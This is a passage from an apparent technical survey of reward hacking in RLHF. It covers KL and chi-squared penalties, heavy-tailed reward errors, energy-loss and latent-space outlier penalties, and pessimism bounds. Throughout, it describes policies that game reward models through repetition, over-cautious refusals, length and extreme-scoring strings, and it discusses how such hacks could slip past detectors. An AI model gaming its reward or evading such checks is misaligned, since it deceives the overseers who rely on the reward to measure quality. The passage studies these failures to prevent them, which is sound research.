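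Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the role of data. The bound from Aouad and colleagues fills that gap, implying that the divergence budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested it with reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of KL-penalised RL, which reweights 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by the exponential formula. They did not run PPO, which according to Gao and colleagues uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The logarithmic growth may still hold for PPO, but a specific budget in nats probably doesn't carry over.

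If training periodically replaces the SFT model in the penalty with the current policy, k rounds at strength λ have the same theoretical optimum as one round at λ/k. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports significantly higher true reward with these resets than with a single stage. This complicates the comparison with early stopping. The path training takes evidently matters too, and the exact solution doesn't account for it.

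### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of the reward exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Extreme rewards are still rare, but the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of their probability, so a policy can produce them more often without incurring a large penalty.

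Suppose the probability that an SFT response scores above t is t⁻³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 0.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the SFT model, raises its average reward by more than 5 points, yet its KL divergence from the SFT model is only about 0.07 nats. If the threshold rises and the policy produces these responses proportionally less often, the reward gain stays the same and the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the reward is normally distributed, the divergence instead grows with the threshold, because high-scoring SFT responses become rare much faster.

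The theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the SFT model. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy's quality can be no better than the SFT model's in the limit as the divergence approaches zero. Even a strong KL penalty does not prevent this reward hacking, because the policy diverges too little to be penalised much.

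The same paper shows that if reward errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as λ falls, provided quality has no ceiling. This is because the factor exp((quality + error)/λ) in the exact solution is a product of one term for quality and one for error, so when the two are independent, the error doesn't weaken the selection for quality. They aren't independent in the example with the 0.001 hack, where the error belongs to a particular bad response.

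To test whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. These scores were roughly normal, while scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, and the best one scored about 1.9 points above an average response. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 points but add 13 nats of KL divergence. They could not search all possible strings, but nothing they found would make this kind of hack worthwhile.

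There are further reasons to doubt that this failure happens in ordinary RLHF. The theorem shows that a hacking policy exists, not that training reaches it, and PPO can hardly reinforce a response that appears about once in a billion samples. Kwa and colleagues themselves think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training. They also note that a bounded reward rules the problem out. Bounding changes the reward rather than the policy penalty, and it has a drawback where true rewards are themselves heavy-tailed, as with trading profits.

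But light tails don't make the KL penalty sufficient. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which should not happen under the positive theorem if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of quality, and that the features that produce large overestimates also make responses worse. The looping refusal of the deer question fits that description.

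### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a measure of distance for this purpose. They replace it with the chi-squared divergence,

½ (C − 1), where C is the average of π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) over the policy's responses.

KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, and chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so chi-squared gives a much larger penalty when a response becomes a thousand times more likely. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of an overrated response by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ). Under a chi-squared penalty, the factor in the 0.001 example is only about 1 + r/λ. At λ = 0.5 this is about 11, so the hack's probability is 1.1 per cent instead of 96. In this example, chi-squared suppresses the hack more than the KL penalty that held it to 5 per cent.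 It also triples the probability of a rare response that is truly better by 1 point, while that KL penalty multiplies it by 2.2.

The case for chi-squared also rests on an inequality. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on SFT responses, its average absolute error on the policy's responses is at most

√(C · ε²).

So the penalty limits how much the reward model's error can grow as the policy moves. In the example, the hack contributes an error of 5 on one response in a thousand, which gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.16 on SFT responses and would barely show up on a validation set. For the policy that produces the hack 96 per cent of the time, C is about 915, and the inequality allows an average error of 4.8, which equals the actual error.

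Huang and colleagues construct a case where no value of λ makes a KL penalty work well. Half of the SFT model's responses are decent. Of two rare responses, one is excellent and the other is worthless, as are all the remaining responses. The comparisons happen to include neither rare response, so the reward model may mistake the worthless one for the excellent one. If it does, a KL-penalised policy with a small λ moves most of its probability to the worthless one. With a large λ, the policy stays so close to the SFT model that it keeps producing worthless responses. A chi-squared penalty can be weak enough to let the policy favour the decent responses without putting much probability on a rare response missing from the comparisons.

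Their algorithm, χPO, makes only a small change to DPO. The implied reward becomes λ times the sum of the ratio and its logarithm, which corresponds to applying both penalties. They prove that with enough comparisons χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover adequately, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every candidate policy. χPO is a form of pessimism, because the policy gains little from high scores that the data can't support. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that the implied rewards are bounded, and the best λ depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

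Penalising chi-squared divergence also partly solves the heavy-tail problem. The policy that gained 5 points with a KL divergence of 0.07 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 12,500. More generally, if rewards have a finite variance under the SFT model, a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small gain in average reward.

A chi-squared penalty on whole responses can prevent a modest, consistent change of style, because small changes in token probabilities compound over a long response. If a policy raises the probability of each of 200 tokens by 10 per cent, the log-ratio is about 19, but the ratio is about 190 million. Huang and colleagues clip the differences in implied reward to contain such extremes. Like KL, though, chi-squared does not account for what a response says.

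### Penalising energy loss in the final layer

A policy constraint can use the network's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The energy loss of a layer is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over the tokens of a response. If the input for one token is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (1, −1, 0.5), the energy falls from 6 to 2.5, a loss of 3.5.

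They found that the final layer's energy loss rises during RL in several models, and that it rises most in responses that GPT-4 labels as hacked. Their method, EPPO, subtracts a multiple of the change from the reward:

r(x, y) − η |energy loss of the SFT model − energy loss of the policy|.

The SFT model's energy losses can be computed once per prompt before training. If its energy loss on a prompt is 2.0 and the policy's is 3.5, the response's reward falls by 1.5η. The policy's wording can change freely, provided the final layer's energy loss stays close to the SFT model's.

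In the same experiments, PPO without a penalty got much worse late in training. PPO with a KL penalty avoided the decline but improved less, as one would expect if the penalty acts like early stopping. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4 comparisons that EPPO won and lost against PPO with a KL penalty; the rest were ties.

| Base model | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
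| Llama3-8B | 59 / 11 | 46 / 21 | 51 / 20 | 57 / 18 |
| Llama2-7B | 49 / 22 | 56 / 21 | 41 / 26 | 55 / 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 / 26 | 36 / 34 | 41 / 21 | 49 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59 / 12 | 46 / 23 | 47 / 17 | 51 / 15 |

EPPO wins more often than it loses in all sixteen cases, though only narrowly on harmless prompts with Mistral-7B. On Llama3-8B, Miao and colleagues also added the energy-loss penalty to InfoRM. The combination beat InfoRM alone by 46 to 17 per cent on helpful prompts and 60 to 15 per cent on harmless ones. This suggests that a policy constraint can still help after an information bottleneck has regularised the reward model. They did not compare the combination with InfoRM plus KL, so the result doesn't show that the constraint has to be the energy-loss penalty.

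The theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiments. The paper gives an upper bound on the mutual information between prompt and response and argues that rising energy loss lowers this bound, making responses less relevant. But the bound contains the energy loss plus an offset, and by the paper's definition the offset is minus the average energy loss. The bound therefore depends on how much energy loss varies between prompts, and an equal rise on every prompt would leave it unchanged. Energy loss may well be a useful warning sign of hacking, but why it works is still unclear. IBL also measures departures in a hidden representation, but it uses the reward model's instead of the policy's.

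### Staying near the SFT model and near the last update

In PPO with a KL penalty, the penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, and PPO's limit on each update keeps it close to the most recent policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that these two constraints increasingly conflict. As training moves the policy away from the SFT model, fewer policies lie close to both that model and the most recent policy, and the best policies may be close to neither.

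They replace the single penalty with a weighted pair:

λ [w KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + (1 − w) KL(π ‖ π_recent)].

The two penalties are equivalent to one KL penalty towards a blend of the SFT model and a recent policy, proportional to π_SFT^w · π_recent^(1−w), so the reference point moves with the policy. On 1,000 test prompts about helpfulness, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, standard PPO beat the SFT model 80.9 per cent of the time. PPO with both penalties and clipping beat it 90.4 per cent of the time, and won 60.4 per cent of direct comparisons with standard PPO. He and colleagues also turn the objective into a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, called DAR, which does not use PPO.

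A moving reference also weakens the protection against reward hacking. Each round multiplies the blended reference by exp(r/λ). If the rounds continue until the policy stops changing, it ends up where an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient wλ would put it. In the 0.001 example, with λ = 1.25 and w = 0.4, the hack's probability would be 5 per cent after the first round and 96 per cent in the end. So part of the improvement could come from a weaker constraint towards the SFT model. He and colleagues partly address this by showing that their variants reach a higher learned reward at the same divergence, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments such an increase brought no gain in gold reward. The judge's verdicts are better evidence of improvement, at least for the amount of training that the judged policies received.

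### Where training keeps the KL term

The KL penalty was still the standard starting point for learned reward models in 2025 and 2026. The energy-loss work includes it in the definition of RLHF and uses PPO with the penalty as a baseline, as do He and colleagues. He and colleagues also review methods that do without a reference model, for example by controlling length or adding a supervised loss, and conclude that whether to use the penalty depends on the task.

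Practice is more divided for verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code and returns 1 or 0. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero for such rewards and cites other recent work that does the same. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) keep the KL term when they state the general objective. These are research papers, and commercial models may be trained differently.

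The exact solution suggests that researchers would drop the penalty here because, when the reward is reliable, a strong penalty mostly prevents the policy from learning. If the starting model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, the optimal policy at λ = 0.5 solves it only about 7 per cent of the time, however long training runs. At λ = 0.1, the figure is over 99 per cent.

Verifiers also make mistakes, such as accepting a wrong solution that passes the tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training against a fixed, faulty verifier and concludes that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees a low rate of hacking only if the starting model rarely hacks and the policy stays close to it. Dropping the penalty removes that guarantee, so doing so makes most sense when the verifier has few errors for the policy to exploit.

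## Penalising the policy for outliers in the reward model's latent space

Miao and colleagues designed IBL, their penalty on the policy, after seeing that the responses GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from the SFT model's responses in InfoRM's latent space. The policy's other responses lay among the SFT model's.

### Where hacked responses fall

The observation covers Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the team encoded responses from the SFT model and from the policy after RL, and marked those that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked. They used fifteen sets of prompts, including AlpacaFarm, the helpful and harmless dialogues, questions with false premises, multilingual trivia, everyday physical reasoning and safety tests. They report the same pattern in all sixty combinations of model and prompt set.

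They first plotted the responses with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay together. The SFT responses and the normal policy responses form a shared cloud, and the hacked ones sit apart from it. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than larger distances, so a gap in the plot is a poor measure of how far apart two groups are. A second set of plots gives stronger evidence by showing each response's distance from the SFT responses in the full latent space. The hacked responses again form a separate group, at much larger distances.

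The sixty combinations share four models, one training recipe and one way of labelling, so they are not independent tests. The plots also don't show error rates, such as the share of outliers that GPT-4 considered normal. Miao and colleagues were more cautious in their 2024 conference paper, which first reported the pattern for policies trained from Vicuna-7B. They wrote that outliers "generally" indicate overoptimised responses and that "most" overoptimised responses are outliers.

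Policies trained without InfoRM provide some further support. In the energy-loss work, Miao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B policies against an ordinary reward model, with and without the energy-loss penalty, and used InfoRM to examine the responses. The penalty greatly reduced the number of outliers on all four sets of prompts, and GPT-4 found far fewer hacked responses on the three sets of dialogue prompts. Both counts therefore fell under a method that doesn't use the latent space. But any method that keeps a policy close to the SFT model would probably reduce outliers, whether or not they were hacks.

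### How GPT-4 labelled hacked responses

GPT-4 read a prompt, a response and the descriptions of repetition, over-caution and drift, and had to answer yes, no or invalid. It was to answer yes if the response matched at least one description. Miao and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2024 and took the descriptions from earlier reports of common failures.

In the energy-loss work, Miao and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against human judgement. Two annotators with experience in alignment research judged 200 randomly chosen AlpacaFarm cases using the same descriptions, and reconsidered the cases they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Miao and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the annotators in 97.5 per cent of cases.

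How impressive this agreement rate is depends on how many of the 200 responses were hacked. If only ten were, labelling every response as not hacked would produce 95 per cent agreement. The labelling prompt in that work also differs a little from the one printed with IBL. For example, it includes an explicit rule that refusing a request for harassment or violence does not count as hacking, however strongly worded the refusal. Since the annotators used the same descriptions as GPT-4, the check shows only that GPT-4 applies them much as people do.

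Summaries of Reddit posts allowed a more direct comparison of latent outliers with human judgement, without GPT-4 in between. GPT-4 could not reliably identify hacked summaries from a simple description, so the team used outliers in InfoRM's latent space as the labels. Human annotators looked for summaries that were long-winded, included irrelevant details or repeated the original post. They agreed with InfoRM's labels in 95 per cent of 200 cases, though the significance of that figure again depends on how many summaries were hacked.

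### The penalty step by step

IBL lowers the reward according to how far the response is from the SFT responses. It needs a trained InfoRM and a set of SFT responses.

1. Before RL, encode the SFT responses with InfoRM and store the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their latent vectors.
2. During RL, let the policy write a response and encode it with InfoRM to get its latent vector s.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of s from the SFT responses.
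4. Subtract γ times this distance from the response's score, and train the policy on the result.

The distance is

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

and the objective becomes

maximise over π: E[r(x, y) − γ D(s)].

The covariance matrix records how widely the SFT responses vary in each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of this matrix to measure how far a response is from the mean relative to that variation. Suppose the latent space has two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations 2 and 0.5). Responses at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean in ordinary distance. The first is one standard deviation away, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1, while the second is four standard deviations away, so its distance is 4. With γ = 0.1, the value that worked best in the team's tuning, the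 penalty lowers their rewards by 0.1 and 0.4 points respectively.

The distance also depends on correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates nearly always rise together in SFT responses, a response that is high in one and low in the other has a large distance, even if each value is common on its own.

The two-coordinate example makes the penalty look stronger than it is in a real latent space. Each coordinate contributes about 1 to the squared distance of a typical SFT response, so with 128 coordinates that response is already about √128, or 11.3, from the mean. If the latent vectors are roughly normal, about 95 per cent of SFT responses have distances between 9.9 and 12.7. At γ = 0.1, a typical one loses about 1.13 points. PPO compares each outcome with an expected outcome, so only differences in the penalty between responses matter. A response that is otherwise typical but four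 standard deviations out in one coordinate has a distance of about √(128 + 16) = 12. It loses only 0.07 points more than a typical SFT response, rather than the 0.4 expected from the two-coordinate example. To lose one extra point, it would have to be about 18 standard deviations out in that coordinate.

The penalty is also small compared with the score. Moving one standard deviation further out in any direction adds at most γ, or 0.1 points, to the penalty. The score probably varies by about a point among SFT responses, because a reward model with 74 per cent accuracy and matching confidence typically scores the two responses in a pair about one point apart. If a policy could raise its score along one direction and change nothing else, it would gain far more than it lost. IBL can therefore stop a hack only if the hack's distance is large relative to its gain in score. This can happen if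 the hack differs from SFT responses in many directions, if it moves in a direction where they hardly vary, or if the score levels off far from the data.

### Other distances and other latent spaces

In the one comparison of distances that Miao and colleagues report, on Llama2-7B and AlpacaFarm prompts, Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked responses well from the SFT responses and normal policy responses. With Euclidean distance, which ignores spread, the hacked responses overlapped heavily with the other two groups. With cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between vectors, all three groups were concentrated near zero.

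InfoRM's training may explain this. As calculated earlier, a bottleneck with β = 0.1 limits the latent representation to a few nats per pair, so most coordinates must carry very little information. In such a coordinate, the encoder gives nearly every SFT response the same mean, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.05. A hacked response with a mean of 0.5 in that coordinate is ten standard deviations out. This difference would add little to the Euclidean distance, because the few informative coordinates vary much more.

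If this explanation is right, it weakens the claim that the penalty responds only to what matters for preference. In training, InfoRM adds noise with a standard deviation near 1 to an uninformative coordinate, so the decoder can learn little from a shift of 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance would then be most sensitive where the score is least sensitive. It might still be good at detecting unfamiliar responses, but not for the reason the team gives. The explanation also assumes that the distance uses the encoder's means. This is unclear from the published formulas, because the latent vector's definition includes the noise but the formula for IBL doesn't show it. If the noise is included, it would hide a shift of 0.5.

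The choice of latent space matters as well as the choice of distance. The team plotted the same kinds of responses in an ordinary reward model's latent space and found that they were more scattered and that some of the outliers did not show reward hacking. Miao and colleagues had already found only a weak correlation between outliers and overoptimised responses in reward models without a bottleneck. An ordinary hidden state also encodes topic, layout and wording, so a harmless response on an unusual subject can be an outlier too.

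From this, Miao and colleagues conclude that the outlier pattern is unique to InfoRM and that IBL applies only in its latent space. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the comparison changes both the training objective and the size of the representation, which falls from thousands of numbers to a few hundred at most. One could isolate the effect of the bottleneck by training an ordinary reward model with a 128-coordinate layer and no information penalty, then measuring Mahalanobis distances in that layer. The energy-loss results show that hacking can leave a trace in hidden states trained without a bottleneck, although those states are in the policy rather than the reward model.

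### Computing cost

Multiplying a vector of k numbers by a k-by-k matrix takes on the order of k² operations, and k is between 64 and 256. Miao and colleagues say the KL penalty requires computation proportional to the vocabulary size V, typically 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. They conclude that IBL is much more efficient during RL.

Taken literally, their figures don't always show IBL needing less computation than the KL penalty. With 256 coordinates, k² is 65,536, which is more than the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. But IBL needs this calculation once per response, while the KL penalty needs its calculation at every token, or about 13 million operations for a response of 400 tokens.

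Both numbers are small compared with the computation needed to run the networks. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 5.6 trillion for those 400 tokens. A KL penalty requires running the SFT model on every response to get its token probabilities. IBL requires only InfoRM, which has to process the response anyway to score it. IBL therefore saves one pass through the SFT model per response, plus roughly 14 gigabytes of memory for that model's weights at 16-bit precision. The policy still has to generate the responses, which often takes most of the time in RL.

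The comparison also leaves out the preparation before training, when the SFT model must answer a large set of prompts and InfoRM must encode the answers. With 128 coordinates, the covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries to estimate, so a few hundred answers would not be enough. The mean and covariance can then be stored and reused across runs if the SFT model and InfoRM stay the same.

### What the penalty compares

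Miao and colleagues describe IBL as distribution-level regularisation, in contrast to the token-level KL penalty. IBL treats the SFT responses as a distribution, using their mean and covariance, but it penalises each policy response separately, regardless of how the policy's responses are distributed as a group.

A policy that always produced a response at the SFT mean would have a distance of zero, the lowest possible, whereas the SFT model itself would have an average distance of 11.3. A penalty that compared the policy's distribution with the SFT model's would be zero for the SFT model and large for this policy, whose distribution is a single point. IBL instead gives the policy a slight incentive to write responses that are more average than the SFT model's own. It's unclear whether real text can get close to the mean in 128 coordinates at once, but the penalty does nothing to preserve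 variety.

The KL penalty compares two distributions, even though implementations compute it token by token. IBL works on whole responses and measures their features instead of their wording.

This gives the policy freedom that a KL penalty does not. Suppose the policy opens half its answers to the deer question with a phrase that the SFT model would use once in a thousand. Each such answer has a log-ratio of about log 500, or 6.2 nats, from the opening alone, and at λ = 0.1 it loses 0.62 points. A refusal whose probability rises from one in a thousand to one half loses the same amount, because the KL penalty depends only on the probabilities. Under IBL, the new opening adds no penalty if InfoRM gives the answer the same latent vector as before. The refusal loses more the further its latent vector is from the mean. The policy can also reorder its tips, change its tone or settle on a single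 phrasing without a penalty, if these changes don't move the latent vector away from the SFT responses.

IBL also differs from the KL penalty in using the same reference for every prompt. A KL penalty compares the policy's answer to the deer question with the SFT model's answer to that question, while IBL measures every response against the same pooled mean and covariance. The latent vector can still reflect whether a response fits its prompt, because InfoRM reads both.

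Pooling matters most if the SFT responses form several groups. The RL prompts are about half helpful and half harmless, so many SFT responses are probably either substantive answers or refusals. Suppose one coordinate separates them, with answers centred on 3 and refusals on −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 10. An answer at 3 and a refusal at −3 then both have a distance of 0.95 in this coordinate, so the penalty for refusing the deer question is no larger than for answering it. A response halfway between them would be at 0 and receive no penalty, although few SFT responses are there.

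The energy-loss penalty avoids this problem by comparing the policy with the SFT model on the same prompt. The 2024 paper's index for detecting reward hacking also avoided it, because it did not assume a single cloud. It grouped the policy's responses into clusters and measured the Euclidean distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response. Miao and colleagues have since replaced that index with the share of policy responses that a statistical test flags as outliers, and the test uses the same pooled Mahalanobis distance as IBL.

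### Hacks inside the SFT cloud

IBL can miss a hack whose latent vector resembles those of ordinary SFT responses, such as the refusal in the two-group example. It can also miss a confident falsehood if the labellers failed to notice such falsehoods and the bottleneck therefore kept no information about accuracy. The reference also includes the SFT model's own faults. If repetitive answers like the one about the chinchilla are common enough, they widen the cloud in the direction of repetition.

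The evidence is fairly reassuring for the kinds of hack that GPT-4 looked for. These include over-cautious refusals, which appeared as outliers even on the harmless prompts, where justified refusals must be common. InfoRM evidently separates many misplaced refusals from appropriate ones, so the two-group example probably overstates the problem for refusals. But GPT-4's labels wouldn't identify a falsehood or flattery inside the cloud.

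Most of the hacked responses in the 2024 plots came from policies that were trained against an ordinary reward model and had no incentive to stay close to SFT responses in InfoRM's latent space. IBL creates that incentive, so a policy might find hacks that InfoRM places inside the cloud of SFT responses. A low count of outliers under IBL cannot rule this out, because the penalty reduces distance by design. GPT-4's labels are more independent of the penalty. On Llama2-7B, Miao and colleagues report that adding IBL to InfoRM further reduced the share of responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked across four sets of prompts. So the policy does not seem to have switched to refusals or repetition that InfoRM fails to detect, at least in runs of that length.

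### Good responses outside the cloud

IBL can also make the opposite error and penalise a real improvement because the SFT model never produced anything like it. RL is useful partly because it can find such responses. If the SFT model always gave four short tips and people would prefer a worked feeding plan, InfoRM might well place the plan outside the cloud. IBL would then reduce the plan's reward just as it would reduce a hack's, because the distance doesn't distinguish unusually good responses from unusually bad ones.

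The team's plots suggest that this was rare in their experiments. Normal policy responses stayed among the SFT responses on all fifteen sets of prompts, including those from policies that had improved on the SFT model. GPT-4's comparisons are consistent with this, since adding IBL to InfoRM did not reduce win rates on helpful prompts, where the effect should have been visible if the penalty strongly limited improvement. The penalty is also small. At γ = 0.1, a good response four standard deviations out in one coordinate loses only the 0.07 points calculated above.

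On AlpacaFarm and the helpful prompts, IBL made the policy's answers shorter than InfoRM alone did. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a further reduction in length bias, but IBL could also be pulling answers towards the SFT model's usual length. That would do no harm where the extra text is padding, but it would make answers worse where a question needs a longer answer than the SFT model tends to give.

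These experiments are a mild test of this error, because the SFT models had trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with capable chatbots. Their responses already included many good answers to everyday questions, so the policy had little need to produce outliers. A weaker SFT model, or a task that requires skills it lacks, would be a harder test. In that case, the team could recompute the mean and covariance from a later policy as training progressed. But if a reward hack had already become common, the new reference would include it, and the penalty on it would shrink.

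## The latent penalty as pessimism about the reward

Miao and colleagues arrived at IBL by looking at where hacked responses fell, but they also give a theoretical argument for it. They claim that in InfoRM's latent space IBL is equivalent to pessimism, which means optimising the policy against the lowest reward consistent with the data instead of the best single estimate. The argument explains the penalty's form, but their experiments don't meet several of its assumptions.

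### Why a single estimate can mislead

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example of the problem that pessimism addresses. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If it does, raising its score always lowers the loss, so a fully trained reward model scores it infinitely higher than the first. An unconstrained policy then always gives the third response and earns a true reward of 0.

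A pessimistic method keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well and judges a policy by the lowest value that any of them assigns to it. A thousand comparisons leave little doubt that the first response is better than the second by about a point. With only a single comparison, the third response could be much better than the first or much worse. The method judges the third response by the worse possibility, so the policy chooses the first.

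The idea of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates by trying actions. A policy trained against a fixed set of human comparisons has the same limitation.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The same three researchers had worked out a version for human comparisons a year earlier. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = w·h. Here h is a fixed vector that describes a prompt and response, such as a pretrained network's last hidden state, and only the weights w are unknown. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives an estimate ŵ. The plausible weights are those that satisfy

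(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ_c (w − ŵ) ≤ c²,

where Σ_c is the average over all comparisons of (h_chosen − h_rejected)(h_chosen − h_rejected)ᵀ. This region is an ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions where the compared responses differed a lot and long in directions where they hardly differed. The radius c is large enough for the region to contain the true weights with high probability, and it shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons.

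If m is the average feature vector of a policy's responses and v is a fixed reference vector, the policy's worst-case value over the ellipsoid is

ŵ·(m − v) − c √((m − v)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (m − v)).

Suppose the estimated weights are 1 and 0.5, with a margin of 0.1 on the first and 1 on the second, and v is zero. A policy whose average features are (2, 0) has an estimated reward of 2 and a worst case of 1.8. A policy whose average features are (0, 5) has a higher estimated reward, 2.5, but a worst case of −2.5, because the second weight could be as low as −0.5. Pessimism therefore favours the first policy.

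Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy comes close to the best policy if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses well. They also construct a four-response problem in which optimising the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 points on average for any number n of comparisons, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

They acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They suggest a penalty during policy training as one substitute, such as the one that kept OpenAI's InstructGPT close to its starting model. The theory therefore also gives a reason to use KL-style penalties, so it cannot by itself show that IBL is the better choice.

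### From the ellipsoid to IBL

Miao and colleagues' proof starts from the same ellipsoid and reaches the IBL objective in five steps.

1. Assume that the reward is linear, r = w·h, with features h from a fixed encoder.
2. Take the ellipsoid of plausible weights around the estimate ŵ.
3. Replace Σ_c with 2Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the SFT responses' features. This is correct if both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the SFT model, because the variance of a difference between independent draws is twice the variance of one.
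4. Find the lowest plausible reward of each response. For any change u in the weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |u·h| ≤ √(uᵀΣu) · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h). The ellipsoid limits the first factor to c/√2, so the lowest reward is ŵ·h − (c/√2) √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h).
5. Measure the features from the SFT mean μ instead of from zero. The square root becomes the Mahalanobis distance D, and c/√2 becomes the coefficient γ.

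The result has the same form as IBL. The objections that follow are original analysis, except where they credit a paper.

### Linear rewards and fixed features

InfoRM's decoder is a multilayer perceptron, so its score is not linear in the latent vector. IBL nevertheless measures distance in the latent space. If the decoder's final layer is linear, the theory would fit better with the activations that feed into that layer as the features and the distance measured there.

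Linearity matters most far from the data. Suppose one coordinate records length, and the comparisons put its weight at 0.5 points per standard deviation, plus or minus 0.05. Even in the worst case, an answer ten standard deviations longer than average then gains 4.5 points. Pessimism does not discourage this answer, because every reward function in the ellipsoid extends the trend in a straight line. If extra length stops helping after two standard deviations, the true reward function lies outside the ellipsoid, and the worst case within it gives no protection. Gao and colleagues illustrated this extrapolation problem with very long answers.

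The ellipsoid treats the encoder as fixed, so it covers only uncertainty about how to weight the features. It does not cover errors that arise because the bottleneck has discarded something relevant, even though InfoRM learns its encoder from the same comparisons as its decoder. Zhu and colleagues also fix the features to simplify the theory, and note that in InstructGPT the features could change during reward training.

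### Comparisons and SFT responses

Miao and colleagues defend the third step by observing that preference datasets typically contain responses from the SFT model. Their own experiments are an exception, because the comparisons come from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, which contain responses from other models, and the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT.

The mismatch can make the penalty too small where the reward model is most uncertain. Suppose that in some direction the SFT responses have a standard deviation of 2 and the compared responses only 0.5. A response two units from the mean is then one standard deviation out for the SFT responses but four for the compared responses, so the IBL penalty is a quarter of what the comparisons would justify. The penalty can also be too large, in directions where the compared responses vary more than the SFT responses. The substitution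 isn't necessary, since one could encode the compared responses with InfoRM and calculate Σ_c directly. Running IBL with each matrix would help to show whether it works by tracking uncertainty about the reward or by keeping responses similar to the SFT model's.

The two responses in a comparison also share a prompt, so their features need not be independent. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 4 among SFT responses, with 3 due to differences between prompts and 1 due to differences between responses to the same prompt. The proof gives the difference between two compared responses a variance of 8, but the prompt's contribution cancels in the subtraction, so the true variance is 2. The plausible range for the weight on that coordinate is therefore twice as wide as the proof implies. The bottleneck may reduce this problem, because information about the prompt alone does little to predict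 which response people choose.

Treating the chosen response as a random draw does no harm, even though labellers picked it for being better, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves their contribution to Σ_c unchanged.

The late insertion of the SFT mean is also easy to fix. Miao and colleagues argue that the bottleneck's prior keeps the average latent vector near zero, although that prior acts on the labelled responses and not directly on the SFT ones. This argument is unnecessary with Zhu and colleagues' reference vector v, because setting v = μ from the start makes the objective the worst-case improvement over an average SFT response. Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar choice, the most common feature vector in the data.

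### One worst case or many

The fourth step changes the objective. In Zhu and colleagues' definition of pessimism, the minimum applies to the policy's average reward, so a single worst-case reward function is used for all responses. The proof moves the minimum inside the average, so each response gets its own worst case. The two objectives are not equal in general.

Suppose a policy has two equally likely responses, the reward is a single feature times a weight, and the weight lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The feature is +1 for the first response and −1 for the second, so the policy's average reward is zero whatever the weight, and pessimism about the average adds no penalty. Pessimism about each response separately uses a weight of 0.2 for the first, giving a reward of 0.2, and 0.8 for the second, giving −0.8. The average is then −0.3 instead of zero, even though no single weight gives both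 rewards.

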